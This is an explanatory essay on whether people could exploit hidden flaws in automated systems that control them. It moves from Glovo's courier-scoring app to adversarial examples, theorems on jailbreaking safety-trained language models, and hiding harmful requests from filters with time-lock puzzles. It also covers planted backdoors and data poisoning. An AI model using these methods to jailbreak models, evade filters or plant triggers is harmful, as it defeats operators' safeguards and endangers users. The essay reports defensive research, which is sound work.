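# Could people find and exploit a hidden vulnerability in an AI system that controls them?

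## What would it mean to exploit a hidden vulnerability in an AI that controls people?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, what a delivery pays, and whose account stays open. Some follow rules that programmers wrote, while others are trained models that learn their behaviour from examples. Companies and public bodies use both, often in the same product, and the people affected usually have little say. All software contains mistakes, and people who find one can sometimes exploit it. Computer security mostly deals with outsiders who break into machines. People who look for mistakes in a system that already has power over them are a less familiar case.

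### A delivery app and its couriers

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. About 36,500 couriers delivered at least one order through it in 2022. That October, one of them died in a road accident in Florence during a delivery, and the system then sent him a standard message about deactivating his account. The company said an employee had switched off the account by hand and the message went out by mistake. Press reports led Italy's data-protection authority to investigate. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes in unusual detail how such an app governs work. The authority also fined the company €5 million, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

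Couriers booked their shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at four in the afternoon. Those with a higher "excellence score" could book first. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled up completely every day, so a low score meant less work. The score combined four quantities from the courier's last 28 days on the app, each on a scale from 0 to 5. In Florence the formula was:

score = 0.45 × orders delivered + 0.33 × customer rating + 0.17 × work in high-demand shifts + 0.05 × turning up for booked shifts

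Recent work counted more than older work. The program also compared each courier with the rest of the city's fleet. If the lowest value in the fleet was 4 and the highest was 5, it stretched that range to 0 to 5, so a courier with 4.5 came out at 2.5. A separate algorithm assigned orders within a shift based on the courier's vehicle, position and phone battery level, and the distances involved. The system automatically blocked accounts for reasons such as an expired document. In 2022 the company recorded 53,861 blocks and 6,369 deactivations, and a deactivation was usually permanent.

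Foodinho told a Milan court in January 2026 that it had abolished its incentive system, which seems to mean this score, according to LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) describes how companies in many countries still use algorithms to set pay, assign tasks and suspend workers, who often have no effective way to appeal.

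The *operator* is the organisation that runs a system and can change it. Foodinho shared that role with its Spanish parent, Glovoapp23, which owned the platform. The couriers were the *subjects*, the people the system makes decisions about. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can deliberately trigger to make a system act against its operator's intent or its own goal. An *exploit* is a repeatable way of using a vulnerability.

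The booking calendar is an example. Speed evidently mattered there as well as the score, because Foodinho listed the use of bots, programs that book shifts automatically, among its grounds for deactivation. It looked for couriers who had booked two or more shifts on different days in less than a second, which no human can do. The vulnerability was that the calendar accepted requests at any speed, and the bot was the exploit. Foodinho was already watching for this, so the vulnerability was not *hidden*, meaning unknown to the operator.

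Operators sometimes overlook things in their own systems. In July 2023 the inspectors found a second number attached to every Italian courier, a "rating" that the software had fixed at 4.5. It was left over from a version of the app that the company had retired in 2021, and it had remained in the company's database for about two years. Garante Privacy concluded that Foodinho learned of the number only through the inspection. The number was not a vulnerability, because nobody could do anything with it.

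Most software bugs are no use to an attacker. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Schneier (2021) reserves the word "vulnerability" for bugs that an attacker can deliberately trigger and take advantage of. He treats tax law as a kind of code, and his example of a bug that is not a vulnerability is an error in the 2017 US tax act. The act unintentionally raised the tax on military death benefits that went to children, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. No one could use the error to pay less. Foodinho's identity check, which compared a courier's selfie with a stored one, had a similar bug. Sometimes the app closed itself partway through the check, the server recorded a failed attempt, and the courier risked being blocked through no fault of their own. The company suspended the checks in July 2022 and brought them back in stages in 2023.

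### Where a flaw can sit

None of these flaws required a trained model. Anyone can read the formula for the Florence score and see that customer ratings could move the result by up to 1.65 points out of 5, and missed shifts by no more than 0.25. An operator who wants a different balance knows which number to change.

Face recognition cannot work that way, because nobody knows how to write down, in rules, what makes two photographs show the same person. Developers start instead with a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. There may be millions of them, and unlike the four in the Florence score they carry no names. The developers feed the formula pairs of photographs along with the right answers, and an automatic procedure nudges every weight in whichever direction makes the errors smaller. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make the total

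error(f(x₁; w), y₁) + error(f(x₂; w), y₂) + …

as small as possible, where each *x* is an example, each *y* is its right answer and *f* is the model. After enough rounds the model gives mostly right answers, also for photographs outside the training set.

That total contains only the training examples. For other inputs, the finished weights usually produce a sensible output but occasionally don't. So a trained model can have a flaw with no faulty line of code for a programmer to repair. Even if the code is correct and the training went as planned, the model may accept a photograph of one person as another. Training it further on that photograph may fix the error, but may also change answers that were right before.

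An app like Glovo's can therefore fail in three places, all involved in the face check: the model, the ordinary software around it, and the rules behind both. In a hypothetical case, a photograph fools the recognition program because of a flaw in the model. When the app closed itself halfway through the check, the flaw was in the surrounding software. One of the rules let couriers cancel a shift without penalty until a minute before it began, so a courier could hold a shift that others wanted and drop it at the last moment, and the system would have done exactly what its makers specified. Schneier's tax loopholes are also flaws in rules. He describes how US technology companies shifted profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, a route that opened because the laws of several countries interacted in a way their drafters had not foreseen.

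Many stories about people who "beat the algorithm" involve a loophole in a rule, and a human clerk who applied the same rule would have been just as easy to beat. These stories show that the people being controlled are resourceful, but they are poor evidence that trained models have exploitable flaws of their own.

### Who stands above the system

Foodinho had staff overseeing the system that managed its couriers, but how much they did was disputed. The company denied making any fully automated decisions and submitted an expert report on the role of staff in deactivations. Garante Privacy was not persuaded, because the experts had searched only for records containing a staff member's e-mail address, so their sample could not have included deactivations made by the software alone. A spokesperson for Deliveroo, another delivery company, similarly said in Personnel Today's *Deliveroo, Just Eat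 and Uber face calls for app transparency* that its staff always review terminations over suspicious activity. The companies' statements do not establish how closely staff review these decisions.

Whatever the staff did day to day, the company could change the system, and a court could order it to. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026) records that prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial supervision in February 2026. The Milan judge who confirmed the measure told the company to "introduce an algorithm" capable of guaranteeing riders an adequate income, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo*. The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires a person, not a program, to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and gives the platform two weeks to answer a request for review,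 as Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii* explains. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

Human operators can make such a system harder to exploit. Staff may notice what the software misses, and they can repair the flaw, reverse the gain or punish whoever used it. But they also answer to courts and regulators, so the people the system controls have ways to change an outcome other than exploiting a flaw.

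An AI that no human controls is hypothetical. No court could order it to change its pay formula, and no employee could patch it. The definitions therefore need a small adjustment. Because there would be no operator whose intent could be violated, a vulnerability would be a flaw that makes the AI act against its own goal, and it would be hidden until the AI detected it. The AI would have to find and repair the flaw itself.

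Different evidence bears on each situation. Regulators' findings, court files and surveys of workers come from systems with an operator, so they are direct evidence about those systems. For an AI that answers to no one, the evidence is only indirect. Tests of language models, for example, bear on how much searching an attacker has to do. But those models had no power over the testers' income or freedom, and the testers could try again after a failure. Applying this evidence to an AI that can punish a failed attempt takes further argument, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of it still applies.

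### What a subject can see

How hard a vulnerability is to find depends on what the searcher can see. With *black-box* access a person sees only a system's outputs. With *gray-box* access they can run a copy of it on any input they like. With *white-box* access they can read its internal weights. (Usage varies, and many researchers call everything short of reading the weights "black-box".)

Subjects usually have only poor black-box access. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) found that six of the seven US platforms it studied calculated pay with opaque algorithms that kept changing. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, Dumesnil (2026) describes delivering food for several months to study the apps from the inside. She had seconds to accept or decline an offer, could not see how the decisions were made, and had no person to ask. Foodinho's couriers could see their thumbs up and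 thumbs down but could not link them to a particular customer or order. Because couriers were compared with the rest of the fleet, a courier's score could also change when others changed their behaviour, so someone who tried a new tactic could not be sure whether it had affected the score.

Trying things out is also risky. A courier who probes the system could lose their account, while a security researcher testing a copy of a program loses only time on wrong guesses. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, of whom 40 had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them. The sample was not random, so the figures do not generalise, but they suggest that such a system can already flag ordinary work as suspicious, and it would hardly be less likely to flag deliberate probing.

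Outside disclosures can improve access, however. Once Garante Privacy had published the Florence formula, any reader could work out a rough score for an imaginary courier, which comes close to gray-box access to one component. Italian law requires companies that use fully automated systems to tell workers the main parameters and the level of robustness and cybersecurity, although the regulator found that Foodinho issued no such notice before May 2023 and left gaps in later versions. In an open letter reported by Personnel Today, twelve organisations went further and asked delivery companies to let workers and their representatives test how the algorithms work, so that workers could understand and challenge decisions. The same access would help someone looking for a vulnerability.

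### Four conditions

Subjects can exploit a hidden vulnerability in a system that controls them only if four things are true. A vulnerability exists. They can find it with the access they have. They can use it. And it works for long enough to change an outcome before someone, or the system itself, detects it and closes it. For a single vulnerability the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(exists) × P(found, if it exists) × P(usable, if found) × P(lasts, if used)

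Suppose each of the four factors is 0.7. Their product is about 0.24, so the exploit would probably fail even though each step is fairly likely to succeed. But a large system may have many vulnerabilities, and the people it controls need to exploit only one. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being successfully exploited, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Assuming independence probably overstates this figure, because an operator who watches its logs for one trick will tend to catch similar ones too. Much of the disagreement over whether people could exploit a hidden vulnerability is about which of these two calculations better describes their situation.

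The easiest condition to defend is that vulnerabilities exist. Schneier holds that they will always remain, and he extends to all systems a theorem by the mathematician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal mathematics. The theorem doesn't cover systems such as delivery apps, so this is more a conviction than a proof. Schneier's observation that modern applications generally contain hundreds or thousands of bugs is better support. Even so, people who can try ten inputs a week may be unable to find a flaw that appears for only one input in a billion.

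Someone who finds a vulnerability may still be unable to exploit it. A courier in Florence who learned that high-demand shifts contributed up to 0.85 points to the score would have wanted more of them. But there were only six such hours a week, normally at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday, and couriers with high scores booked first, so the knowledge was most useful to couriers who already had high scores. Exploiting a vulnerability in an AI can similarly take money, equipment or a standing with the system that the finder lacks.

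An exploit also has to last long enough to be useful. The shift-booking bots worked, but their timestamps gave them away. Foodinho's procedure was to suspend the account, give the courier six days to explain, and deactivate the courier if no explanation satisfied it. That stops one person from using the exploit, but other bots can still use it until someone changes the calendar. A flaw can remain long after it is detected, especially if it is in a set of rules. Schneier points out that fixing the tax code can take years, partly because it is hard to tell whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authorities should do it. How long the exploit must last depends on what the subject wants. A courier who wants one Saturday dinner shift needs it to last until they have booked and worked those three hours. Couriers who wanted to take control of the whole schedule away from the app would need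 it to keep working week after week while people checked the logs.

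## Why do trained systems have vulnerabilities that nobody put there?

Training makes a model's total error on a set of examples small. Developers then usually test the model on fresh examples of the same kind and report the share it gets right. Both figures describe average performance. A model that gets 99 per cent of cases right is still wrong on some inputs, and someone who wants to exploit it can look for exactly those. Resistance to attack depends on the worst case near each example. In the notation of the training formula, that is

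average of [ largest error(f(x + d; w), y) over all allowed changes d ]

and it can be huge even when the ordinary average is tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of ordinary test images wrong. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction hurt the classifier most, and it got 99 per cent wrong. People can still read digits with changes of that size. An input that someone has altered like this, often only slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong is an *adversarial example*.

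Ordinary testing rarely turns up such inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable stability, points out that harmful changes take fairly little computation to find, but that random changes are seldom harmful unless they are large.

### A thousand small changes

The simplest explanation takes only arithmetic. Suppose a program multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results, as the Florence formula did with four:

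score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Someone can change each input by at most ε and wants the highest score. They raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

change in score = ε × m × n

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.

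The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equally large and each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. The worst direction is therefore about 32 times as effective as a random one, or 1,000 times with a million inputs. With 1,000 inputs, each random change a tester tries has about a one in 10³⁰¹ chance of matching every sign in the worst direction.

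The four weights in the Florence formula add up to 1, so shifting all four quantities by 0.01 moved that score by only 0.01. A model with thousands of inputs gives an attacker many more small changes to combine, but only if the attacker controls those inputs. If a courier could influence only 50 of the 1,000, and the rest came from customers and satellite positioning, the courier could gain at most 0.05.

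Deep networks, which pass the input through many layers, are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear under small input changes for the same thing to happen. Their attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. Shifting each pixel by 0.007 was enough to change a well-known image classifier's answer.

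The attack works well, but its linear explanation has held up less well. A common kind of network consists of many flat pieces joined at folds, and the explanation depends on an image and its altered copy lying on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which they lay on different pieces, with more folds in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the formula is exact for linear models but more of a useful rule of thumb for deep networks.

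Training on unsuitable examples can't be the whole cause either. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in several kinds of untrained image network, whose weights are random.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

A model uses whatever helps it predict, including patterns people would never notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call a pattern "non-robust" if it predicts the right answer on ordinary data but a small change to the input can make it predict the wrong one. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test how useful such patterns are.

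Researchers altered a photograph of, say, a dog almost invisibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

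A stricter version of the experiment gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7 per cent. Normal training gives 95.3 per cent, so the invisible patterns are a weaker guide than the full picture, but they evidently contain real information about what is in a photograph.

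The team also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly resistant network, so at least part of the weakness comes from the data.

A hypothetical hiring program could have the same weakness. If the line spacing of a CV happened to predict which past applicants did well, training would give the spacing some weight because that would improve average accuracy. An applicant who discovered this could easily change their spacing to get a better score.

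This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same fragile patterns.

This explanation doesn't cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for altered inputs that exploit no predictive pattern and seem instead to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An operator could probably remove such a blind spot by retraining, but the system would relearn a fragile pattern in the data each time. Calling fragile patterns "meaningless to people" may also go too far. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers.

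More recent work looks at how networks often represent more patterns than they have separate dimensions for, which researchers call *superposition*. The patterns then have to overlap, just as three arrows on a flat sheet can't all be at right angles to each other. If the arrows point 120 degrees apart, moving one unit along any of them also moves you half a unit backwards along each of the other two. In a network with thousands of overlapping patterns, an attacker could shift one that matters by slightly changing many that seem irrelevant.

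Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that this interference is at least one cause, and say that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies small networks where the experimenters could control the overlap, and finds that superposition is enough to produce the weakness but that the weakness can also arise without it. The two accounts may fit together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its fragile patterns, so it has fewer patterns to store and they overlap less. This result comes from one independent researcher and needs replication.

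### Inputs that training barely covers

Suppose a program reads thirty yes-or-no facts about each job applicant. About a billion combinations are possible, so a million past applications cover at most one in a thousand of them. The program still produces answers for the rest, but those answers were never checked against an example. Most applicants have familiar combinations, so the unchecked answers hardly affect the program's average accuracy. But someone who deliberately presents an unusual combination may get one of them.

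Goodfellow and colleagues compare such models to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts that looks fine from the expected angle. Their experiments also show that more training examples help only if they are the right ones. One of their networks misread 89.4 per cent of adversarial digits, and training it with random noise added to the images left the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent. Training a network on adversarial examples cut the rate to 17.9 per cent. This method, called *adversarial training*, remains a standard defence. But the improved network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent, and these figures cover only the kind of attack it had trained on.

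### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Better training might in principle remove all of these flaws. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for limits that apply to every classifier. They treat an image with *n* numbers, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A classifier divides that cube into regions, one for each class.

In high dimensions nearly all of the space inside a region lies close to its edge. Take a class whose region fills at most half the cube, and pick a random image from that class. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least

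1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or gets it wrong after some change of size ε or less. Size here means ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each number, add up the squares and take the root. *U* measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and grows as they crowd into a small part of it.

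With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97 per cent. A change of size 1 is small, because a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which makes the cube's longest diagonal about 55. If real photographs were spread out like this, no classifier could be safe.

Real photographs are nothing like that, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and most random grids of pixels look like static. If each of the 3,072 numbers could vary over only a tenth of its range, *U* would be 10³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε passed about 33, which is more than half the diagonal. The theorem would still be true, but it would have almost no bearing on small changes.

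The theorem covers any way of sorting images, including a person's, so if digits were spread evenly over the cube, almost every one would have a close neighbour that a person would misread. That doesn't seem to happen, although nobody in these experiments searched for images that fool people.

Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged handwritten digits, 3,136 numbers each, with CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs, which are more varied and less concentrated, were much easier to attack, as the theorem would suggest. They also note that a classifier might escape the limit by answering "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could then push ordinary images into that region. Finding the harmful change might also take too much computation. They conclude that the question in their title is badly posed, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one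 measures a change. Nobody knows *U* for real images, so the limit for them is also unknown.

### Language models that should both obey and refuse

Language models can also have flaws because their training goals can conflict. Developers first train them to continue text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of those instructions. If a user asks for forbidden information as a line in a play, one part of the training favours writing the line and another favours refusing. Developers can include many such cases in training but not all of them, and in the rest the model may do either. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

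Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a related idea into a theorem. They describe the text that a model produces as a mixture of two sources, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

Safety training makes α small. But the model continues whatever text it receives, and every sentence in the style of the bad source is evidence that this source is the one at work. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by at least about e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. A small α only delays the switch. The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad source, with a length in sentences of

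(1/β) × [ ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ]

Here ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the bad source's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences. The team estimated that for Llama, Meta's family of open models, ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Letting the model write 100 answers and releasing only the best-behaved would add less than one sentence.

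They tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can separate a real model into its good and bad sources, so they trained a copy to show an unwanted behaviour and used the copy's sentences to prompt the original. The original began to behave like the copy after roughly three sentences, close to the prediction. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. They found β about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the raw one. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

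The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, because α would then be zero. It also requires the bad source to stay bad whatever the prompt. The experiments used a stand-in for that source and tested fairly mild behaviours such as "agreeableness". Someone who sees only a model's answers would have to produce suitable sentences without a copy of the model to train. Still, the argument seems sound as an explanation of why reducing a behaviour is weaker protection than removing it.

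### Why a filter may not be enough

An operator that can't fix the model can put a filter in front of it. Many companies buy access to someone else's model, so adding a filter is often the only change they can make. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can work.

Their construction uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that is quick to lock but cannot be opened without a set amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful request in the puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt by letting it determine arbitrary choices of wording. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

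The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model. Cryptographers assume the first but have not proved it. An operator could use a slower filter, but Ball and colleagues reply that if the filter were as powerful as the model, the operator would have to work out how to make the filter itself safe.

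Filtering a model's answers instead of its prompts has a similar limit. They prove that for every model there is another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. "Harmful" here is defined by a standard constructed for the proof, which the filter has no access to. Other versions of the theorem about prompts rely on a secret shared by the model and the attacker, which is close to a planted flaw.

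They concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The main theorem applies to a hiring assistant only if it decodes hidden puzzles and acts on them. They answer that contrived flaws have turned out to be real before, as on Ethereum, a platform for automatic contracts. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million there by exploiting a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a fair warning against relying on filters alone, though it doesn't show that any particular filter will fail.

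None of these theorems shows how hard it would be to attack a deployed system. The result on images establishes only that a harmful change exists, and finding it from the outside could take ten attempts or ten billion. The proofs about language models do describe how to construct attacks, but these require a badly behaved copy of the model or a model that solves hidden puzzles. A courier or job applicant would also need a flaw that changes the decision in their favour through inputs they can alter.

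### What a guarantee costs

For some networks, researchers can prove that no small change to the input will alter an answer. Such a proof is called a *certificate*. Brau and colleagues explain that checking an ordinary network exactly is NP-complete, so with every known method, computing time grows explosively in the worst case. Researchers therefore also build networks that are easy to certify.

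One way is to limit how fast the output can move. Suppose that a change of size 1 in the input can never change the output scores by more than *L* in total. If the winning class is ahead of the runner-up by some margin, then no change smaller than

margin / (L × √2)

can alter the answer. With L = 1, a winning score of 3.0 and a runner-up of 1.6, that is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. The result holds against every possible attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented. To make *L* equal to 1, developers limit every layer to 1, since the limit for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' limits. An ordinary network has layers with larger limits, and multiplying those usually gives an *L* so large that the certificate is useless.

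*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks of this kind with up to two billion weights. A different method, SABR, limits how far each number can change rather than the total distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

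| Images | Changes covered | Right on unaltered images | Right and certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | total distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 for each number | 79.5% | 62.6% | Lai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each number | 52.0% | 35.3% | Lai and colleagues |
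| ImageNet | total distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The distances are very small. A total of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each number by about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255. The loss of accuracy for that guarantee now looks modest, with 92.7 per cent right against 95.3 per cent for the ordinary network in the 2019 experiment. But the certified network had 512 million weights and used extra, computer-generated training pictures. Without those pictures, a version half its size got 85.0 per cent right and 73.2 per cent certified. Protection against changes of eight brightness steps in every number reduces accuracy far more, to only about half of the unaltered photographs.

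Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives a theorem that for some kinds of data the most accurate classifier relies on many weak patterns that every robust classifier must ignore. Ilyas and colleagues show that for other data a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it. The methods are also improving. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised the certified share at distance 1 from 14.2 to 22.4 per cent.

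A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a face check confidently accepts the wrong person, the certificate only ensures that it will keep accepting that person after small changes to the photograph. It also doesn't cover larger changes, such as a different photograph or a rewritten CV, and it doesn't cover loopholes in the rules around the model.

Much less has been certified for language models. They use a component called attention, which in effect multiplies the input by itself, so the output can change faster and faster as the input grows, and no fixed *L* exists. Brau and colleagues know of no network with attention that has been certified at distances comparable to those for image networks. One defence, SmoothLLM, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed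 that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The replacement certificate therefore gives only a probability that the defence works, and it depends on measurements of known attacks.

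## Can a vulnerability be planted on purpose and stay hidden?

People who help build a model can also give it a flaw on purpose. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. On other inputs, the model works normally. If the operator doesn't know about the backdoor, it is a hidden vulnerability that at least one person already knows how to exploit.

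*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that pays a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a program that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle builds in a trigger so that certain tiny changes to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, always lead to approval. It then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change. These applicants are subject to the bank's system, and they exploit its vulnerability without having to find it themselves.

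### How a backdoor gets in

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in the software that runs a model. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners look for it. An attacker can also change what the model learns. If some training examples pair a trigger with a strange answer, the model learns that pairing along with everything else. Researchers call this *data poisoning*.

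An attacker could plant a vulnerability in several ways, none of which would be visible to a delivery company using the finished product. Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, so an outsider can publish pages and hope that a developer collects them. Developers often buy examples for the later stages of training from contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. A supplier like Snoogle, or an insider with similar access, controls the training itself. Someone can also upload a doctored model to a public repository, where other companies download it and build products on it.

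Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because typical inputs don't contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. Language models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and often have more than 32,000 different ones. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about a year. Testing all five-token sequences would take about a billion years. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is hard if, for example, a loan approved because of the trigger looks like any other approved loan.

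Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) add in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made these backdoors harder to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), more specialised methods can reduce the risk, at least in the models researchers have tried them on.

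### About 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, so large models seemed fairly safe from outsiders. A team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger word followed by gibberish.

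The behaviour was harmless. A poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how unpredictable each model's output became. The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

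More clean text may dilute the poisoned examples, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. The same pattern appeared when the team trained existing models further. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

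The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also says that nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. Getting chosen text into a training set is probably harder than writing 250 documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer. The study removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a deployed product.

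A planted behaviour can last until release if the developer wants it to. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, put harmless triggers in the training data for researchers to study. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these triggers switch the model's language up to 99 per cent of the time. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one, a nine-token Latin phrase, through the network. The phrase's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of which language it is using, so a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

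### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues asked how well someone could, in principle, hide a backdoor. Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a string of bits that proves who approved a message. The signer can use a secret key to produce a valid signature for any message. A matching public key lets anyone check signatures but not make them.

They treat each input as a message *m* plus a part *z* that normally matters little, such as the last digits of several amounts. Then they add a signature checker to the original classifier *h*:

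backdoored classifier(m, z) = the planter's chosen answer, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*; otherwise h(m, z)

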